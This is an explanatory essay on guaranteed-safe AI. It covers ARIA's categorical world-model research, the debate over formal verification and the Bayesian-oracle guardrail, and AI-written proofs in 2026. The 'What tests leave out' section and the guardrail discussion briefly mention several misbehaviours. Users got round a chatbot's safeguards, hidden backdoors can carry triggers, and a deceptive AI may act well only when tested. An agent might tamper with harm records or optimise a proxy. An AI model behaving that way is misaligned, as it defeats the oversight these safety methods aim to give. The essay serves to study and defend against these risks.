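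In *Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) address this problem by adding exact observations to the theory as new symbols with their own rule. They prove that one can always rewrite the result in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. The method works for comparing a measurement with a definite value, but not for comparing two continuous measurements with each other. They also define Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules in this general setting and prove that the two agree when the evidence is certain, which Jacobs had shown for finite cases. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that partial Markov categories could provide a setting for a continuous version of their own method, but leave that for future work.

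This paper is also the most direct evidence that TA1.1 research builds on Jacobs's work. ARIA supported all three authors, including Sobociński, a TA1.1 lead. In the abstract, they name the work of Cho and Jacobs as one of the theory's starting points, and they thank Jacobs, among others, for discussions and feedback.

World models must also describe change over time. If a machine has a 1% chance of being faulty on each day of the week, a model must show whether faults on different days are connected, because one long fault and seven unrelated short ones have very different consequences. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) extends the systems theory of David Jaz Myers, another TA1.1 lead, to track these connections. When two systems join, their possible histories join as well, and the theory can include unknown choices named in the Oxford manner.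 Wang calls the use of this kind of modelling for safer AI "still hypothetical at this stage".

The same goes for Jacobs's calculus, since none of these papers verifies an AI system. The largest network in the December 2025 paper is for diagnosing diseases in children, and the relevant part of it has nine variables. The authors list automatic redrawing of diagrams as future work. A neural network that outputs probabilities is a channel, so it could already appear in a diagram as one box. But ARIA also wanted to look inside large neural networks, and the work on channels has so far produced no way to do that.

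## The case for guaranteed safe AI and the objections to it

A language for world models helps with safety only if people can write accurate models in it and prove things about them with reasonable effort. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that they can. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme. Jacobs is not an author, and his work on probability does not commit him to either side of the debate.

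The argument has four premises: tests cannot cover every situation an AI system will meet; a proof can cover every situation that a world model includes; people, with help from AI, can write good enough models and specifications; and AI can reduce the effort of producing proofs enough to make them practical. Critics have mostly attacked the premise about models and specifications, while the evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the effort that proofs require.

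### What tests leave out

ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe harder cases. Someone who tampers with a model can hide a backdoor that is almost impossible to find without knowing the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

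Tests can still be used to estimate failure rates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the authors say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This estimate is optimistic, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. It also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

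Proponents of guaranteed safe AI take civil engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of a good theory, but not that one is available for AI. Nobody has a theory of how a chatbot's advice affects its users that compares with the theory of loads on a bridge.

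A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, as one multiplication did for every failure rate in the ten-step machine example. This claim is hardly controversial, because it is only about cases inside the model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not insist on a complete proof. It grades verifiers from 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Standardised tests are at level 2. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where an automated search comes with a figure for how much of the space of possible cases remains unsearched.

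### Whether the world can be modelled

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. He says engineers have known this for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed it.

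Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to be complete, as long as it explicitly includes the possibilities it can't settle. A model of a pedestrian can allow both that she steps into the road and that she doesn't, and the verifier must then show that the car is safe either way. They cite several works on the mathematics of such unknown choices, including Liell-Cock and Staton's on imprecise probability. But the more possibilities a model allows, the harder it is for a system to be safe in all of them. A car that had to be safe whatever every pedestrian did could hardly move down a busy street, so its engineers would have to rule out some behaviour, and they might be wrong about it.

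The authors also argue, more ambitiously, that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible if the most worrying AI scenarios are. Those scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and such a system would have to predict the world well. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to model. But people cannot audit a model that exists only inside a powerful AI system, and the authors themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

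They also give a simple formula for a model that is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the system is safe for n steps inside the model. The chance that the system is safe in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, which gives the following figures:

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Guaranteed chance of a safe day |
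|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.86% |

These are minimums, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Still, a model that is right 99.9% of the time supports almost no guarantee over a day. The authors therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. They would also monitor the system for signs that the model no longer fits. If such signs appeared, they would hand control to a simpler backup rather than shut the system down, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Monitoring works best when a mismatch can be detected before it causes damage, so it would help with a grid that is slowly drifting out of its expected range, but much less with a single irreversible action.

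The two sides disagree most about biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one proposal in this field would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early applications. Both can be right, depending on the specification. A machine that refuses a fixed list of sequences only has to compare strings of letters. But Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some limit. Its world model would have to include how molecular structure relates to disease, and for that system Hatfield-Dodds's objection seems decisive for now.

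### Saying what counts as harm

Even with an accurate model of the world, developers would still have to decide what to forbid. A rule could forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what harm is. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints, may track harm until a capable system starts optimising for the proxy.

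Dalrymple and colleagues concede all this and propose to start where specifications are already routine, for example with robots that must avoid collisions or drones that must stay inside a region. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts also helps. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are a pedestrian, but specifying that a car must not hit one is fairly easy. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

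This is a sensible way to begin, but it is a large concession, because the paper's argument is urgent mainly for very capable, general-purpose AI, and specifications for such AI are the hardest to write. The paper's best defence is that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, so they share the problem.

### A bound that comes from data

Learning about harm from data is one way to avoid writing the rules by hand. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the risk could be too high. The guardrail keeps a collection of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as observations come in. Each theory is in effect a channel from proposed actions to outcomes.

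They explain the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee always listens to its most pessimistic member, it never underestimates the risk. This is ARIA's rule that a limit must hold for every model in a class, and it can be very restrictive. They soften it by taking into account how plausible each theory is. They multiply each theory's current probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then adopt the prediction of the theory with the largest product.

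Suppose three theories disagree about the danger of opening a valve in a chemical plant:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| C | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 6.4% chance of harm, and the most pessimistic theory gives 100%. The cautious rule picks theory B and so assumes a 50% chance. The guardrail becomes less strict as observations accumulate. If they raise theory A's probability to 99% and leave B with 0.99%, A has the largest product of probability and estimated harm, and the estimate falls to 1%.

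Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm. The proof requires that the true theory is in the collection and starts with a probability above zero. It also requires that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which is rarely the case when a system's actions change the world. They treat dependent data separately. Their theorem doesn't give a general figure for how much data is enough. With less data, the estimate can be too low, and the 50% in the example would be far too low if theory C were true.

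Omitting the true theory from the collection is like omitting a way to fail from a world model. The evidence then favours whichever theories come closest to the truth overall, and these may be wrong about the rare event that matters. An agent might also tamper with the record so that harm occurs but does not appear in the data. The method needs a source of data about harm, which the authors leave to future work. The method replaces the handwritten specification and the search for a proof with a very large statistical calculation, but like the older plan, it depends on having the right hypotheses.

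### What proofs cost

Researchers have long been able to prove software correct, and have done so for a C compiler and the seL4 operating system kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observed that industrial engineers rarely do this, even for medical devices and aircraft, and predicted that AI would make the practice mainstream. Engineers had avoided it because it took so much labour, which amounted to years for seL4.

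A large neural network is much harder to prove things about than a kernel. Dalrymple and colleagues would mostly avoid the problem by verifying what the network produces. If an AI system translates a program from C into Rust, the proof only has to show that the two programs do the same thing, however the system arrived at the translation. Another option is to replace the network. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that extracted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers, wrote it as a Python program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He called this a toy example, but thought it promising enough to propose a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, like the ban on selling drugs without them. No one has extracted a comparable program from a frontier language model, so his proposal would currently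 ban artificial general intelligence entirely.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, not just practical. He reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. In the discussion under Dickson's post, a collaborator of Tegmark's, apparently Steve Omohundro, countered this type of argument by pointing out that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems so that verification is feasible. Another commenter, a self-described "great proponent" of code that carries its own proofs, still found the proposals Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

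The same Tegmark collaborator wrote of AI reaching the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and expected this to "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The part about theorem proving has come true. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, which the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own.

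In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests these libraries by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems. Fuzzing checks only the inputs it tries, whereas the theorem covers every input under 64 megabytes. Proofs for 239 test entry points took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

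This is good evidence for the part of the argument that looked most speculative in 2024. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them, because the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked every step. Nobody had to prove anything about Claude either. This is the division of labour between search and checking that Dalrymple wanted for Safeguarded AI.

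The guarantees are narrow. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, so a verified library could still return a wrong answer that no assertion catches. They cover only the chosen entry points, and they assume a program with a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Far more real-world systems use x86 processors, which are harder to model. That limitation may not last long. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers the whole run of one x86 program under Linux, and believes it is the first of its kind.

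A dispute earlier in the year showed how easily people overestimate such guarantees. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) lists reports of vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries of Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified code. Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that he had learned to be precise about what a proof guarantees and to resist simplifying for a wider audience, and that the company was revising its documentation. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles thinks that AI has now made formal verification mainstream and is very optimistic about it, but being told that a system is verified doesn't make him feel much more confident in it.

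Some software has specifications that are easy to get right. In April 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, which develops the proof assistant Lean, launched a community challenge to verify code from the messaging app Signal (Bhargavan 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*). Slides by Tegmark (2026) include an example from the cryptographic code, a function that stores a large number in five pieces and rearranges them for speed. The rearranging makes it hard to see whether the function is correct, but the requirement that the output equal the input modulo a fixed number p fits on one line. Most software has no such one-line definition of correctness. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions.

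That bottleneck is much more severe outside software. Fermat's Last Theorem needs no world model, and the library proofs needed only a model of a processor and an operating system, which engineers designed and documented. ARIA's turn towards security-critical software gives it the same advantage. For an epidemic or a power grid, a faster prover only derives the consequences of the assumptions more quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that language models would help here too, by writing world models as probabilistic programs, and expected predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges. Measuring that accuracy means comparing the model's predictions with what the grid or the epidemic actually does, which a proof checker cannot do.
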